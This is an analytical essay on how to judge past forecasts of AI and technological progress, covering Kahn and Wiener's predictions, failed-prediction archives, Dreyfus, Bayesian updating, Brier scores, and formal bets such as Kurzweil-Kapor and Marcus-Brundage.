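In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which included a list of 100 technical innovations to expect by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reported how the list turned out, using an assessment that Richard Albright had published in 2002. Albright asked eight experts from a range of fields to rate each item from 1 to 5:

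- 1, "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that came true
- 2, "Okay": a good prediction that came true
- 3, "Not Yet": it might still happen
- 4, "Oops": just wrong
- 5, "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

Items counted as accurate if their average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% did. The best-rated items included business computers and satellite broadcasts to the home, while the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

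Under this cutoff, one doubtful judge could fail a forecast that came true but seemed obvious. If seven judges answer "Okay" and the eighth answers "Not Yet", the average is 17 ÷ 8 = 2.125 and the item fails. It passes only if one of the seven thought it remarkable enough for a "Bingo", so striking forecasts had some margin. Albright's scale therefore penalized triviality, which Armstrong told his volunteers not to do. This alone makes it unwise to compare Kahn and Wiener's 45% with Kurzweil's 42%.

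Whether a 45% hit rate is good depends on how confident the forecaster claimed to be. Kahn and Wiener stated their confidence ambiguously. They wrote that for each innovation "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" that it would arrive before 2000, and added that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

Perhaps they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to arrive. Only 45 did, so that would be extreme overconfidence, worse than researchers usually find when they ask untrained people general-knowledge questions. Or perhaps they meant only that 90 to 95 of them had a "great likelihood" of arriving, which Muehlhauser suggests might mean a chance of 65% to 90%. If 92 innovations had those odds, they would have expected between 60 and 83 to arrive. In that case they were still too confident, but much less so.

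Muehlhauser favors the harsher reading because of a second list in the book, of 25 possibilities that Kahn and Wiener called "substantially less likely". They described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means a chance between 17% (odds of one to five) and 83% (odds of five to one). He reasons that if everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, each of the hundred items on the first must have had a chance above 83%.

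This seems a little hasty to me. "Substantially less likely" could compare the two lists as wholes, with some overlap between them, and elsewhere Kahn and Wiener described the hundred only as areas in which innovation was "probable". They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict "any particular aspect of the future", which Muehlhauser takes to apply to their broad scenarios and not to the list. He may well be right about what they believed. But although Kahn and Wiener gave a percentage, unlike Good or Vinge, readers thirty-five years later still could not be certain what it referred to.

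### Pace instead of hit or miss

Hit-or-miss grading works poorly for a scenario that describes a whole path. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several coauthors published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research by early 2027 and superintelligence arriving by the end of that year. Nobody can grade the ending yet, and a grader who waits for it ignores the earlier steps. Marking each step as a hit or a miss takes them into account, but it treats a step that came a month late the same as one that never came.

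Graders can instead measure the pace of progress against the forecast. Suppose a scenario predicts that AI systems' score on a test will rise from 20 to 60 in a year, and it rises to 50. A strict grader would record a miss, while a grader measuring pace would record progress at 75% of the predicted speed, because the systems gained 30 of the expected 40 points. If everything in *AI 2027* happened at 75% of the predicted speed, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would stretch to 44, and superintelligence would arrive around December 2028.

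That kind of mark is more informative but easier to misuse. Somebody has to choose the measures, and progress might match a scenario's pace on test scores but reach only half of it on revenue. Averaging the two implies that they matter equally. More seriously, the calculation assumes that the early pace will continue, though in Kokotajlo's scenario the later speed comes from machines taking over the research. If they can't, early progress at 75% of the predicted pace won't have meant much. Von Foerster's population formula matched the data for decades, but the ending it predicted was entirely wrong.

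### An archive with no place for hits

The website Boys Who Cried AI takes the opposite approach, giving each forecast one target year and one of two labels, "open" or "closed". The site doesn't name an author. The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* quotes the site's preface word for word, so it evidently describes the same project, which it credits to Patrick Grady.

The entry on Vernor Vinge gives 2023 as the predicted arrival date but omits his statement that he would be surprised if it came after 2030. Someone who read only this entry would think it was already settled whether his forecast had come true.

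It could be an oversight, but other entries suggest a pattern. The engineer Jeff Hawkins wrote in 2005 that he expected genuinely intelligent machines "within the next few decades", and would be surprised if they took more than fifteen years. The archive marks his entry closed using 2020, the date after which he would be surprised, but does not use the equivalent date for Vinge. In both cases it uses the earlier of two possible deadlines. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a window of 2005 to 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", and his forecast also appears under 2010, though the explanation adds that nothing had happened by 2020 either. The investor Masayoshi Son said in 2017 that the singularity would come within thirty years and that computers would beat people on IQ tests within one. His entry is labelled "Singularity" but closed in 2018, the deadline for the IQ-test prediction.

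Graders sometimes use the later date in a range. This archive gave Mark Zuckerberg the full ten years of his "five to ten". If it had used the later date for everyone, it would have had to leave Vinge's forecast open.

Graders sometimes justify a verdict with evidence about a different claim from the one quoted. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. The archive lists this as incorrect because the number of American radiologists has grown and AI has not replaced them. That is a good reason to reject his advice about training, but it doesn't show whether the software reads scans better than a radiologist does, which was the part of the forecast with a deadline. He may have been wrong about that too, but one would have to compare their readings to find out. Critics make the same mistake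 when they cite continued employment as evidence against Herbert Simon's forecast.

In *Methodology & scope*, the site's editor or editors promise not to editorialize about anyone's judgment or motives, and the entries are short and mostly factual. But the selection of forecasts is itself a form of editorializing. A forecast qualifies only if it names a specific year or short window, yet the entry for Andrew Ng quotes his statement that AI could automate certain tasks "either now or in the near future" and assigns it to 2021. More importantly, a forecast whose date has passed qualifies only if events have refuted it or its author has retracted it, so the site has no category for forecasts that came true.

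The list includes 34 forecasts, 20 closed and 14 open. The closed ones are all failures by construction, so they don't show that 100% of forecasts fail. One of the open forecasts is by the journalist Kevin Roose, who wrote in 2025 that one or more AI companies would probably claim in 2026 or 2027 to have created AGI. Statements by OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive in September 2026 give him a decent case that this has happened. If he is right, his forecast can't stay open, but the archive has no category for forecasts that came true.

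## What the record can support, for skeptics and for proponents

An archive that lists only failures can't show how often forecasts fail. Skeptics can still argue that the failures are a reason to put little trust in today's forecasts of an intelligence explosion, and proponents can argue the same about the skeptics' doubts, since skeptics have also made mistakes.

### The skeptics' argument

The skeptics' simplest argument is a list of failed forecasts. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big "AI Takeover" Come at a Cost* summarizes one by the business professors Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith, which starts in the 1950s and includes the disputed forecast that *Life* attributed to Marvin Minsky. Perone's *The same old historicism, now on AI* quotes a similar list that the psychologist Steven Pinker made in 2008. Pinker recalled the domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars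 of his childhood, none of which arrived, and said that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. He was right, but this only removes a bad reason for expecting a singularity. One could also list imagined things that did arrive, such as video calls and trips to the Moon.

The economist Bryan Caplan gave a stronger version in *AI Bet!*, where he estimated that "at least 95%" of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. If that is right, someone with no special knowledge of AI should expect it to disappoint too, and anyone who thinks it is an exception has to explain why. This argument doesn't depend on past forecasters having been foolish. Caplan accepted that AI might be an exception, though he doubted it.

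Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a similar argument about predictions that technology will destroy civilization. It grants that people should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction separately, but finds that so many have spread in such similar ways that there seems to be a common pattern. If people would expect an apocalypse whether or not one was coming, their expecting one now is very little evidence that it is.

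The weak point of Caplan's argument is the 95%, for which he gave no count. The judges who assessed Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations thought about 45% had arrived by 2000, although a technology can arrive and still fall short of its promises. Caplan also compared AI with other new technologies, but the record would have looked much better for AI if he had compared it with other things people said computers would never do.

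### The proponents' argument

Alan Turing gave the best version of the proponents' argument in 1950, when there was hardly any record to argue from. He listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including learning from experience, using words properly, having a sense of humor and enjoying strawberries and cream. He noticed that people rarely gave reasons for these claims, and he suspected that they had seen machines that were each built for a very limited purpose and concluded that all machines must be limited.

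Turing's explanation is more useful than a tally of skeptics' failed predictions because it gives a reason to expect more failures. If people infer what machines can never do from what current machines can't do, their predictions will keep failing as machines improve. Claude Shannon suggested another reason in 1963, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes. He thought that people extend the past in a straight line, while technology tends to grow exponentially, and that they predict faster trains but dismiss airplanes as too fanciful. He concluded that most prophecies are far too conservative.

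Machines have since done several of the things on Turing's list, but this doesn't show that they will eventually do everything. Some claims of impossibility are correct. People who said that nobody would ever build a perpetual-motion machine have been right so far, and they had better reasons than what existing machines could or couldn't do. A proponent therefore has to consider why a skeptic named a particular limit, as well as how many earlier limits machines have passed.

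### Two recent skeptical forecasts

Caplan backed his argument with a bet. ChatGPT got a D on his fall 2022 midterm in labor economics, and Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at Epoch AI, offered to bet that AI would soon do much better. Barnett wins if an AI gets at least an A- on five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Barnett says in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won all 24 of his previous bets.

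Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan reported that this would have been the fourth-highest score in the class, and said he felt surprise and "no small dismay". He hasn't formally lost, since the bet runs until 2029 and requires five exams. But he had expected AI to keep doing badly for six years, and it did well within three months on the exam that prompted the bet. His long winning streak was poor evidence about AI, though it was good evidence that he bet carefully.

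The economist Joshua Gans fared better. He was in the room in 2016 when Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would soon do better than radiologists, and he found the argument compelling. But in their later book *Prediction Machines*, he and two coauthors concluded that people would keep five roles in medical imaging "at least in the short and medium term". People would choose which image to take, use live images during procedures, interpret the machine's output, train machines on new technologies, and overrule the machine when they had information it lacked.

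That forecast has held so far. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo Clinic radiologist who still interprets scans herself, although software she helped to build saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years and that a shortage remains. Growing demand for health care explains some of that. Gans and his coauthors also took less risk than Caplan, because "medium term" has no end date. If radiologists disappeared in 2040, both a critic and a defender of the book could claim to be right.

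### How experts defend missed forecasts

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts over almost twenty years and studied what the experts did when their forecasts failed. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* puts the total at about 28,000 forecasts by some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who were on average only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that other people did even worse than the experts, while simple algorithms did better. The result therefore doesn't show that experts know nothing, as people often assume. It gives people a reason to distrust both expert forecasts and their own hunches, but no reason to trust their hunches over an expert's.

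Tetlock also compared how far experts changed their minds after a miss with how far they should have. Many defended their original view instead. CXO Advisory, an investment-research site, summarizes three of the defenses he catalogued as "off on timing, close call, bad luck". Tetlock had written about the close-call defense in 1998, in a paper subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right". Forecasters have a motive to look for ways history nearly went differently only when they miss.

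In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had been wrong about the timing of his radiology forecast but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. His 2016 remarks partly excuse the timing. The New Republic quotes him as saying that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and then that "it might be 10 years", but even ten years ends in 2026. He also now expects AI and radiologists to read most images together. That is hard to reconcile with his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, and anyone who followed that advice was misled about the direction as well as the timing.

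Skeptics who predict that progress will stop can use the same defense, that they were right but early. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote of computers' abilities that "the boundary may be near". If he meant all computers, he was wrong, because sixty years later they are still improving. A defender could reply that the boundary is still ahead.

Forecasters can defend a failed prediction by saying that the event almost happened. Someone who forecast that Quebec would leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by just over one percentage point. Ray Kurzweil said something similar about the few predictions for 2009 that he conceded, writing that even those "were not all wrong". Skeptics predict that something won't happen, so when it does, they can say that it didn't really happen. Caplan's first explanation for GPT-4's A was that its training data included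 his blog post about the exam, which gave the answers.

That suspicion was reasonable, and Caplan tested it. Friends who knew the subject assured him there was no new training data, and he later gave GPT-4 an exam it could not have seen. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 74 out of 90, when about 50 was enough for an A. Caplan introduced the result with the Gospel passage about doubting Thomas.

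The funding cuts of the 1960s and 1970s were partly a response to disappointing results, though a defender of the early AI forecasts could blame the cuts for the forecasts' failure. Muehlhauser describes how the American government canceled its funding for machine translation after an advisory committee found in 1966 that nobody had achieved general scientific translation or was about to. A forecaster can't call a cut bad luck if it came because the field had fallen behind the forecast.

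Barnett had a chance to use this defense as a skeptic. Before his bet with Caplan, he and Tamay Besiroglu had bet at even odds that AI progress would be slow. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction-market page, they would win if no more than one of several milestones had occurred by 1 January 2026. The milestones included a score above 80% on every part of a broad knowledge test and a training run on hardware worth $1 billion. They could have blamed the sudden flood of investment in AI, but one of them wrote in a comment on the market that his timelines "were simply too long", and that he had not noticed that existing trends already implied a loss unless progress slowed considerably.

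Any of these defenses can be true. For example, Turing's forecast about conversation came true late. But a forecaster whose date was too early still got the date wrong, and should give a new one so that others can check the forecast again. In a 1945 passage that Perone quotes, Karl Popper complained that prophets run very little risk of exposure because they can always retreat to less sweeping predictions.

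### What Dreyfus got right

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, his 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus argued that AI researchers repeatedly had early success with simple problems, made large claims based on it, and then ran into unexpected difficulties. He thought that people understand ambiguous sentences from context and recognize objects largely without conscious thought, and that programs following explicit rules could do neither well.

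Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be poor, partly because Dreyfus had written his dissertation on Heidegger. After reading it, he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". Most AI researchers realized by the mid-1970s that their problems were much harder than they had thought, about ten years after Dreyfus told them so. Muehlhauser says they hardly answered Dreyfus and often misrepresented him when they did. The longest early reply was probably Papert's (1968) MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*.

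Dreyfus was easy to misunderstand because he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when, as Muehlhauser shows from other parts of Dreyfus's report, he meant a digital computer programmed with the methods of his day. Other people used the term loosely too. Shannon said in 1961 that recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer from any that then existed. A later essay by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describes two schools of early AI, one based on logic and the other on statistics and networks modeled on the brain. The logic school held that minds and digital computers were both systems for manipulating symbols, so it was easy to confuse the machine with that school's way of programming it.

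Whether Dreyfus was wrong depends on whether his claim was about digital computers in general or only about rule-following programs. Today's language models are neural networks, descended from the statistical school, and they run on digital computers, so they refute the broader claim. But they help his case if he meant only rule-following programs, because researchers got machines to handle ambiguous language only after adopting other methods.

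The charitable reading doesn't fit everything Dreyfus wrote. He concluded that in the long run researchers would have to think of "non-digital automata", which is hard to read as a remark about programming. He later denied having claimed that AI's achievements were impossible. Hinton similarly said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis. In both cases, it is fairer to judge the claims by what an attentive reader or listener would have understood at the time. By that standard, Dreyfus gets a good deal of credit for his diagnosis but none for his claim of a general limit.

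Turing had already answered part of Dreyfus's case. Some of Turing's contemporaries argued that no set of rules could describe human behavior, so no machine could reproduce it. Turing replied, in a passage quoted in *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, that we know of no circumstances in which we could say, "We have searched enough." Ten years of failed programs could show that some methods didn't work, but not that every method would fail. Optimists can abuse this reply to excuse any amount of fruitless searching.

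Dreyfus did not become more cautious. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he argued that limited early success is no basis for predicting final success, since someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky if he keeps going. That is a good argument against hasty optimism, but he also said there was no reason to think researchers were making any progress toward AI, or that AI was even possible. A reader who trusted him in 2012 because he had been right in 1965 would have been badly prepared for the next ten years of AI progress.

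### What one missed date is worth

How much the lack of an intelligence explosion by 2000 should have changed someone's mind depends on how strongly they had expected one by then. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that in 1965 someone gives a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion by 2100. If one is coming by 2100, she thinks there is a 20% chance that it will come by 2000, so the probability of seeing nothing by 2000 is 0.8. If none is coming by 2100, she is certain to see nothing by 2000, and the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is on one view than on its rival, is therefore 0.8. When 2000 passes without an explosion, her estimate becomes:

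(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44

The missed date should lower her probability of an explosion this century from 50% to about 44%. A skeptic is right that it is evidence against an explosion, but the evidence is weak.

The drop is larger for someone who expected the explosion early. If she had thought it had a 60% chance of coming by 2000, assuming it was coming at all, the probability of seeing nothing by then would have been 0.4, and her estimate would fall to about 29% (0.4 ÷ 1.4). I. J. Good's missed date should therefore have troubled people who shared his timetable much more than those who shared only his argument.

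Later evidence can also reverse the change. Suppose today's machine capabilities are twice as likely if an explosion is coming this century as if none is. Her odds after 2000 were 0.8 to 1, so they would become 1.6 to 1, or about 62%. A skeptic might say these capabilities are equally likely either way, which would leave her at 44%. Informed people disagree mostly about that likelihood ratio, and rereading the old forecasts won't resolve the disagreement.

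Some forecasts are too vague to affect the estimate. Herbert Simon forecast computer music that critics would accept, but he didn't specify how many critics, so an admirer can call the forecast fulfilled by finding two who like a piece, and a doubter can call it a failure by finding two who hate it. If a doubter would announce failure 90% of the time whether Simon's general view of machines was right or wrong, the likelihood ratio of each announcement is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and even a hundred such announcements would leave a 50% estimate at 50%.

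John McCarthy said in 1977 that intelligent machines would take "five to 500 years", which nobody can prove wrong before 2477. The engineer John Pierce had objected to such open-ended forecasts in 1961, when Minsky offered several bets on what computers would eventually do. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Skeptics also make a claim that can't be proved wrong when they say that machines will never "really" understand but don't say what would count as real understanding. The fact that nobody has proved them wrong is therefore no evidence that they are right.

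### What a miss costs the forecaster

Good's phrase "more probable than not" gave him some protection, which the Brier score can measure. The score is usually the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
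|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 51% | 0.240 | 0.260 |
| 75% | 0.063 | 0.563 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.903 |

If Good meant 51%, his miss scored 0.260, which is 0.010 worse than the 0.250 a person with no opinion would have scored by saying 50%. If he meant 95%, his score was 0.653 worse than that person's. He never gave a number, so nobody can calculate his real score.

A skeptic in 1965 who gave the machine a 10% chance of arriving by 2000 would have scored 0.010, far better than Good on any reading of his words, so the table isn't a general defense of Good. But a single forecast can't show whether the skeptic had better judgment or was lucky. Someone who gives each of a hundred events a 51% chance should be wrong about 49 of them, and checking this takes a long list of numerical forecasts.

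### Failures that come together

Ten failed forecasters provide ten separate pieces of evidence only if their forecasts were independent. Suppose that each failure had a likelihood ratio of 0.8, as in the invented example. If the ten were independent, the combined ratio would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, which would lower an estimate of 50% to about 10%. But if all ten had relied on one mistaken assumption, their failures would show only that the assumption was wrong. The combined ratio would then stay close to 0.8, and the estimate close to 44%.

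The early AI scientists shared assumptions. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which says these scientists believed that a few great principles underlay all intelligent behavior and that they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else. Another historian reports that most of them expected to learn how people think within years. They also knew one another and worked in a handful of laboratories. When chess turned out not to contain the secret of intelligence, everyone who had thought it did was wrong for the same reason, so their errors weren't independent. Some later forecasts aren't independent either, because 18 of those that Muehlhauser sorted came from one close-knit circle of futurists.

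The same correction applies to the proponents' list of fallen limits. Many people doubted that machines would write essays, translate well, pass university exams or hold a conversation, and language models did all of these within a few years. This is closer to one large surprise than to four separate defeats for the skeptics, because the doubters had mostly been generalizing from rule-following programs, and one new method proved them wrong on all four. It is therefore weaker evidence about whether the next limit will fall than four separate surprises would be.

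### The forecasts people remember

People also remember some forecasts better than others. Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and qualify their opinions. The foxes forecast more accurately. But according to CXO Advisory, the media tend to prefer hedgehogs, who are more decisive and flamboyant. The forecasts that survive in old newspapers therefore come disproportionately from the less accurate group.

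Lists of failed AI predictions leave out people who made none, such as Shannon and Pierce. In 1963 Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. He expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years in programs that used rules of thumb, but nothing spectacular in that time from attempts to simulate the brain's nerve cells. Muehlhauser thinks these expectations look reasonable in hindsight, and that Shannon's reputation was probably greater than Simon's or Minsky's. Pierce told McCarthy and Minsky that he did not know what was going to happen.

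Proponents also select their evidence when they collect foolish remarks by skeptics. "No machine will ever write a good sonnet" is worth quoting once a machine has written one. A skeptic who had said it might take sixty years would have been more accurate but much less quotable. A reader who knows only the two sides' collections will think that everyone in the argument expected either everything by 1980 or nothing ever.

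### Three different conclusions

People draw three conclusions from the missed dates: that the forecasters were unreliable, that their method was unreliable, or that the event won't happen.

The record clearly supports calling Good, Simon and Minsky unreliable about dates, since they missed by decades. But that doesn't automatically make today's forecasters unreliable. AI researchers noticed the early failures, and Muehlhauser found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. At a 1984 panel, near the height of the next boom, researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn colleagues about inflated expectations.

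There is also good evidence that the early method was unreliable. Researchers judged how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard it was for people. Computers could already do difficult mathematics, so understanding an ordinary English sentence seemed unlikely to be much harder. This reasoning failed badly, and anyone who uses it today deserves the same distrust. Many current forecasters instead extend measured trends in what AI systems can do. Their method has weaknesses too, as von Foerster's population formula showed, but Simon's mistakes aren't evidence of them. Experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting an event decades away gets that feedback. That is a reason to distrust precise dates from anyone, including a skeptic who is sure that nothing will happen before 2100.

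The missed dates are very weak evidence that an intelligence explosion will not happen. To support that conclusion, a skeptic needs an argument about the explosion itself, for example that each improvement in AI makes the next so much harder that progress slows down. Such an argument might well be right, and it would be equally strong if Good had never named a date.

Proponents face the same gap. GPT-4's grade showed that Caplan had underestimated AI, and that one bad exam is a poor guide to how the next model will do. It did not show that machines will design ever better machines, because students can get an A in labor economics without being able to do that.

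## Forecasts whose terms were fixed in advance

Bryan Caplan could not dispute what his bet on economics exams required, because he and Matthew Barnett had written down which exams would count and what grade the AI needed. Other forecasters have tried to do the same for AGI and the singularity by using resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. These rules prevent some arguments, but a test can become outdated, and sometimes nobody runs it.

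### Kurzweil against Kapor

In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. One computer competes with three people, and each of three judges interviews each of the four by text for two hours. Each judge then says which candidates are human and ranks all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must fool at least two judges and have a median rank equal to or higher than that of at least two of the people. A three-member committee chooses the judges and the human candidates. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they name, sit on the committee and together pick a third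 member with middle-ground views.

This is far stricter than Turing's five-minute test, and even a perfect imitation could fail. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart, and each ranked them at random and called only the lowest one a machine, the computer would get a median rank of 3 or 4 half the time and pass. In another sixteenth of cases, it would get a median rank of 2 but still pass because it tied with or beat two of the people. Its chance of passing would therefore be 9/16, or about 56%.

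The rules call for at least three such trials but don't say how many the computer must pass. With three trials, the perfect imitation succeeds 92% of the time if it needs to pass only one, and 18% of the time if it must pass all three. Unless the committee settles this before the interviews, it will choose the standard after seeing the results.

Some of the wording is also out of date. The rules require each judge to be a "Human", defined as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even through "the use of an external computer". Read literally, this excludes almost anyone who owns a phone. Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change a rule that proves unfair or unworkable, or that conflicts with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. They will probably need to, but each change is something new they could dispute.

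The bet is still open. Kurzweil didn't claim victory when the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges in 2014. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found it lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. In September 2025, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, showed an 85% chance that an AI would pass in time. A commenter on *AGI When?* argues that Kurzweil should lose under a literal reading of the rules, because nobody will train a model to lie well enough about being human. That seems too strong, since researchers have already gotten models to pass as human using only a prompt, though in shorter conversations.

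By January 2030, Kurzweil could have won the bet but missed his forecast about AGI. In a June 2024 email that Marcus (2024) published, he told Gary Marcus that he still expected AGI by 2029 and still defined it as AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can". A machine that can talk like a person for two hours might not meet that definition, because it could still be unable to run a month-long project.

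### Marcus's lists of tasks

In the same email, Kurzweil wrote that equaling the best human poets is a higher bar than AGI. Readers have raised much the same objection to Marcus's bets.

In 2022 Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029. He listed five tasks, such as understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and said Musk would win if AI could do three of them. Fortune (2022) reports that other experts raised the pool to $500,000, and that the writer Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil's. Musk didn't respond, so only Marcus was committed to the terms.

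Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed on ten tasks, of which AI must be able to do eight by the end of 2027. Judges accepted by both men will have broad discretion to decide the outcome. A task counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried.

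Marcus and Brundage say that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game. Two others, writing legal briefs without invented cases and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, need an expert's ability. The remaining four, which "push to the limits of the most proficient humans", are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

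A reader commented that few people could produce the books, screenplays or discoveries, and that these tasks verge on superintelligence. Brundage can't win without one of them, because the rest of the list contains only seven tasks. He would therefore lose the bet even if AI became as capable as a good professional in every field.

The terms are fair as a bet, since Brundage accepted them, and he and Marcus said openly that they drew on criteria for both AGI and "intelligence on par with leading humans". They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but not that fewer than eight would show AGI hadn't arrived. Anyone who uses the list that way is setting a standard that most people couldn't meet.

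Brundage also took poor odds. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one Brundage chooses. He therefore needs more than a 91% chance of winning (20/22) to come out ahead on average. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17%. The site's users also gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and answer questions about it before 2030, so their doubts were evidently about the hardest tasks.

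The judges have not ruled, and Marcus's reported statements conflict. After GPT-6 Astra launched, he wrote that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten as far as he knew, as quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* reports that he credited Astra with one or two of his criteria. Both statements could be honest, because the list leaves a lot to judgment. For example, no one can prove that 10,000 lines of code contain no bugs. Marcus and Brundage have also amended the list since publishing it. They specified the length and quality of the obituaries. For the mathematics, they limited the task to proofs that build on existing libraries of checked results and required success on 20 out of 20 papers.

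### Forecasters who grade themselves

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who complained that AI stops seeming magical once people understand it, posted *My Dated Predictions* on 1 January 2018. The list covers self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He promised to score it every New Year's Day until 2050 and has published a scorecard each January since.

He gave most items a "no earlier than" date, a "by" date or both. For example, he expected a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He will be wrong if somebody builds one before then but right if nobody ever does, so this forecast can be too pessimistic but not too optimistic. An item with both dates can fail either way, which makes it a better test of his judgment.

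One of those was that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Brooks later marked the prediction as having come true in 2023, with ChatGPT and similar systems. They were the next big thing, but they also use deep learning, so a strict grader could have marked the prediction as still open. Brooks graded himself leniently, much as Kurzweil did on computers in clothing, and so the success of language models counted as a correct prediction by a skeptic.

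A forecaster who expects fast progress had similar trouble within eight months. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) made ten predictions about what AI could do by the end of the year, giving five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%. Its author reviewed them in August with help from two AI models. AI had clearly achieved a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and clearly couldn't yet plan a wedding for 100 guests, but she was unsure about a child's birthday party, because every step seemed feasible but she couldn't find anyone who had let an AI do the whole thing.

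She had also given a 20% chance to an AI writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. By August, AI systems had answered more than a dozen open research questions, and she decided the prediction had come true early. But several people then told her that the systems couldn't explain their work well enough to write such a paper. She now calls the result ambiguous as worded but achieved "in spirit".

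Planned Obsolescence warns that its tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. This problem affects every attempt to fix terms in advance. Work that a forecaster can define precisely enough to grade is often work that a developer can train a machine to do, so AI tends to meet clear criteria before it has the vaguer ability they stand for.

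### Vinge's signs of failure

In a February 2007 talk at the Long Now Foundation, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, Vernor Vinge imagined elderly enthusiasts in 2045 asking what had happened to the singularity. He thought the most plausible explanation was that people had never worked out how to write the software.

He described what that would look like. Programming would remain a job for human engineers. Large software projects would fail so badly that their owners had to abandon them, and attempts to automate whole systems, such as air traffic control, would end in disaster. Customers would then lose interest in faster chips that nobody could use properly, so manufacturers would stop improving them even though physics still allowed it. People would end up with only wonderful entertainment and enormous databases.

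Vinge believed in the singularity, and his list is useful because events could count against his forecast long before its deadline. So far they mostly haven't, since machines now write a large share of new code at AI companies and demand for advanced chips has grown enormously. But Vinge appointed no judge and set no thresholds. Big software projects have always failed fairly often, so he could have argued about how many failures were too many.

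In 1993 Vinge wrote that if the singularity were not going to happen, hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s. This sign proved hard to judge because he didn't specify which measure of hardware he meant. The clock speed of ordinary processors stopped rising quickly around 2005, but manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip, and total computing power kept growing. Skeptics and proponents could therefore each cite a measure that supported their view.

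### Metaculus's four tests

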